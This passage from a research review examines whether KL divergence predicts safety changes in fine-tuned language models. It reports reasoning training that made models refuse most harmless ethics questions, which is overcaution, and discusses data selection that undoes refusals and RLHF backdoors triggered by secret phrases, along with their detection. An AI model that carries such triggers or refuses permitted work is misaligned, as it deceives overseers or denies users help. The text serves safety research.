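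Their method scores each training example by how far it would push the model's activations towards compliance. To find that direction, they took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. They then trained separate models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring and random sets of 1,000. A judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, marked the responses to harmful requests from several benchmarks. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

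| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses on HEx-PHI | Harmful responses on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca, lowest-scoring examples | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Alpaca, random examples | 9.7% | 36.8% |
| Alpaca, highest-scoring examples | 39.7% | 63.8% |
| Dolly, lowest-scoring examples | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Dolly, random examples | 9.7% | 37.0% |
| Dolly, highest-scoring examples | 91.0% | 91.0% |

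On HEx-PHI, the per-token KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models stayed very low after training on the lowest-scoring examples. Training on the highest-scoring examples raised it substantially, mostly in the first few tokens, as with the other changes to refusals described earlier. Zhang and colleagues plot these values as curves but don't specify the direction of the KL or a threshold.

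KL separated the dangerous models from the safe ones here, but the test was easy. Zhang and colleagues chose the two datasets for their opposite effects on compliance, and they measured KL on requests from a benchmark they also used to measure harm. A developer with those requests could have counted the harmful responses directly. Datasets with less extreme effects would be a harder test, since a random sample of Alpaca nearly tripled the harmful rate on DirectHarm4 but raised it by less than four points on HEx-PHI.

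After Llama3.1-8B was trained on random Alpaca examples, its harmful rate fell from 7.9% to 5.2% on HEx-PHI but rose from 11.0% to 26.3% on DirectHarm4. Results on one set of harmful prompts may therefore be poor predictors of results on another, even when both sets look relevant.

The low reading also accompanied a large relative change. The lowest-scoring Alpaca examples cut Llama3-8B's harmful rate on HEx-PHI by a factor of 17. This happened to be an improvement. If the judged responses are representative samples from the models, we can use the two-outcome formula from earlier to find the smallest average sequence KL that each change requires:

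| Change in the harmful rate | Smallest reverse KL | Smallest forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| From 5.9% to 0.3% | 0.05 nats | 0.11 nats |
| From 5.9% to 39.7% | 0.49 nats | 0.31 nats |

The KL values differ partly because of where the model started. A model that rarely complies has to move further to comply often than to stop complying altogether.

Results are more varied for models trained to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, measuring KL between each pair on prompts that test trustworthiness. Larger shifts often went with larger losses in trustworthiness. There may be exceptions, and the paper's behavioural results suggest where to look for them.

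Under a neutral system prompt, supervised training on worked reasoning raised the average toxicity score from 17.7% to 41.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 31.4%. But reinforcement learning caused the largest increase in stereotyping. A single KL value for each training method could not rank the methods correctly on both measures, but separate values for each kind of prompt could, which is a good reason to report KL by category.

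Even then, the KL reading wouldn't show what had gone wrong, because KL rises whether a model becomes more toxic or too cautious. Supervised reasoning training made models more toxic on one set of prompts and far too cautious on another, which consisted of short questions about ethics. On those questions, the share of correct verdicts fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. Worse moral judgment doesn't fully explain the drop, because the refusal rate on these harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 82.7%.

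Kini and colleagues call KL a useful diagnostic for these losses, which seems fair. It would be more useful for predicting them if a threshold chosen on some reasoning models correctly flagged losses in others.

### The same divergence with different results

Yuan and colleagues, who argue that direction matters at equal drift, derive the point from the approximation that relates KL to changes in the weights. We can apply their algebra to harm instead of task performance. With $u$ and $F$ again standing for the weight changes and the Fisher information matrix, let $h$ be the gradient of a harm score, so that a small update changes the score by $h^{\top}u$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

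$$|h^{\top}u| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\;\sqrt{h^{\top}F^{-1}h}.$$

An update proportional to $F^{-1}h$ reaches this limit, increasing harm as much as its KL allows. The opposite update has the same KL and reduces harm by the same amount, while an update at right angles to $h$ doesn't change harm. The KL therefore limits how much harm can change in either direction but doesn't determine the actual change.

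Yuan and colleagues tested abilities rather than safety. They trained Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with final answers but no reasoning, and still expected it to reason when tested. The forward KL on general prompts rose throughout training, while reasoning performance fell at first and never rose much above its starting level. When they trained only selected layers on the same kind of data, several choices of layers improved the target task and preserved the model's reasoning and general abilities. To compare drift, they kept the original model's output layer fixed, so their KL is a proxy for the divergence between the models users would run.

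For safety, the clearest evidence comes from Sabbaghi and colleagues. They wanted safety training that would survive later fine-tuning by someone else, and assumed only that the later model would stay within some KL budget. They therefore maximised the lowest average reward that any model within the budget could have. For a fixed setting $\lambda$, this replaces the average reward on a prompt with

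$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-R(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad responses. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for 99% of its responses to a harmful request and 0 for the other 1%, which comply. Its average reward is 0.99. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the new objective is 0.82, so the rare harmful responses lower the score by 0.18 instead of 0.01. These responses matter because later training can easily make them more common.

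In their main comparison, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models with this method, FRPO, and with ordinary GRPO. They adjusted the penalties so that all models ended at a per-token KL near 0.1 from the model before safety training. The safety scores at that stage were also nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at the KL and the safety score would have had no reason to prefer either method.

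After later fine-tuning, Mistral models trained with FRPO kept higher safety scores than those trained with GRPO across the 48 settings, even when the updates were small. In another test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the models to be more helpful on 15,000 prompts and adjusted the penalty so that each moved about equally far. Models trained with a smaller $\lambda$ again stayed safer but were somewhat less helpful. A fine-tuned model's safety thus depended on its starting point as well as on how far it moved.

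The method's theory requires the KL over whole sequences, but the measured values are per token. For small budgets, the greatest possible loss of average reward is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is the earlier formula for optimised change, with a correlation of −1. The recommended $\lambda$ is then $\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a $\sigma$ of 0.07, it falls from 0.35 to 0.09 as the measured KL rises from 0.02 to 0.3, and the value that worked best, 0.2, is within that range. Given the mismatch in KL, this agreement makes the formula a useful rule for choosing $\lambda$ but is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning stays within the assumed budget.

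Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL allowed during safety training. Models trained with a weaker penalty, and so a larger KL, were safer after later fine-tuning. They tested only values that preserved helpfulness and the variety of the outputs, so the result doesn't mean that more divergence is always better. It does show that the usual reading of KL can be backwards, since a model that has moved further from an unsafe reference may be the better one to release.

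Suppose safety training reduces the rate of a dangerous behaviour to 1% in one model, and more thorough training reduces it to one in a million in another. Later fine-tuning with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats could raise the rate to 8% in the first model but only to 1.2% in the second. Staying closer to the original model during safety training would therefore leave less margin for later changes.

### Trojans

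A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Trojans are the hardest case to detect with an average KL, because it can be zero on ordinary prompts no matter how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead used KL to compare a single model's responses to different kinds of prompts. They took a Llama 2 model that other researchers had poisoned during RLHF so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They then compared the distributions of the first response token for three groups of prompts: harmful requests from a benchmark of 313, the same requests with the trigger added, and harmless prompts with a similar structure.

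The KL between harmless and triggered prompts was much smaller than the KL between harmless prompts and harmful ones without the trigger. This made the requests that the model correctly refused look anomalous, rather than the triggered prompts, which the researchers had hoped would stand out. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", while it often began its answers to both harmless and triggered prompts with "Sure".

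This result shows that a high KL between groups of prompts can reflect a safety behaviour working as intended. It doesn't show that KL between a trojaned model and a clean one would be small on triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan got a similar result when they compared each of five poisoned models with its base model, though they measured the size of the change in internal activations instead of KL. They set an alarm at a level that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded.

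| Poisoned model | Triggered harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts without the trigger flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, the alarm went off more often on requests without the trigger than on requests with it. The base model had received no safety training, so both the poisoning and learning to refuse had changed the activations. A single measure of total change can't separate those causes, and neither could KL divergence from the same base model.

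Zhong and Raghunathan had far more success by looking at separate directions of change. They subtracted the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions in the differences, and recorded how strongly ordinary prompts activated each one. They then flagged any prompt whose activation fell outside the usual range. This caught 98.7% of triggered prompts in the first model and all of them in the other four, with fewer than 2% false alarms. The method doesn't need examples of the trigger in advance, but it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. It also needs both sets of weights, and an attacker who knew about the method could try to evade it.

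Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average activations for contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. Across checkpoints, changes in this distance correlated strongly with changes in behaviour (0.81 for refusal and −0.95 for power-seeking). Many of the checkpoints came from the same training runs, so these correlations need the same caution as those for KL. Because the two correlations have opposite signs, a developer also has to learn for each behaviour which way the measurement moves.

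### How often does a low reading miss a serious change?

None of these experiments shows how often models with low KL divergence are seriously harmful. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to fix a KL threshold and a definition of serious harm in advance, then count how many of a large set of models below the threshold are harmful. These experiments compare models chosen for their contrasting behaviour, follow a single training recipe, or report penalty strengths instead of measured divergences.

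Elcock and colleagues come closest to testing whether divergence tracks safety changes. Even with their strongest KL penalty, 13 of 112 alignment measures (about 12%) shifted. It would be wrong to treat 12% as the chance of a safety failure when KL is low, because some of the shifts may have been improvements, many of the measures came from the same few models, and a penalty coefficient is not a KL measurement.

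In the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues, by contrast, low KL did coincide with little change in safety, even on prompts that the measurement hadn't covered. The run's per-token KL was about a tenth of the lowest values typical of the 48 fine-tuning settings. This is only one case, so it can't show how reliable such readings are.

A useful study would need a fairly large collection of models. If none of 60 independently trained models with low KL had a serious safety loss, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such models is below about 5%. Sixty checkpoints from one run wouldn't support that conclusion because they aren't independent, and 60 models trained on similar harmless data wouldn't support it for models with deliberately planted trojans.
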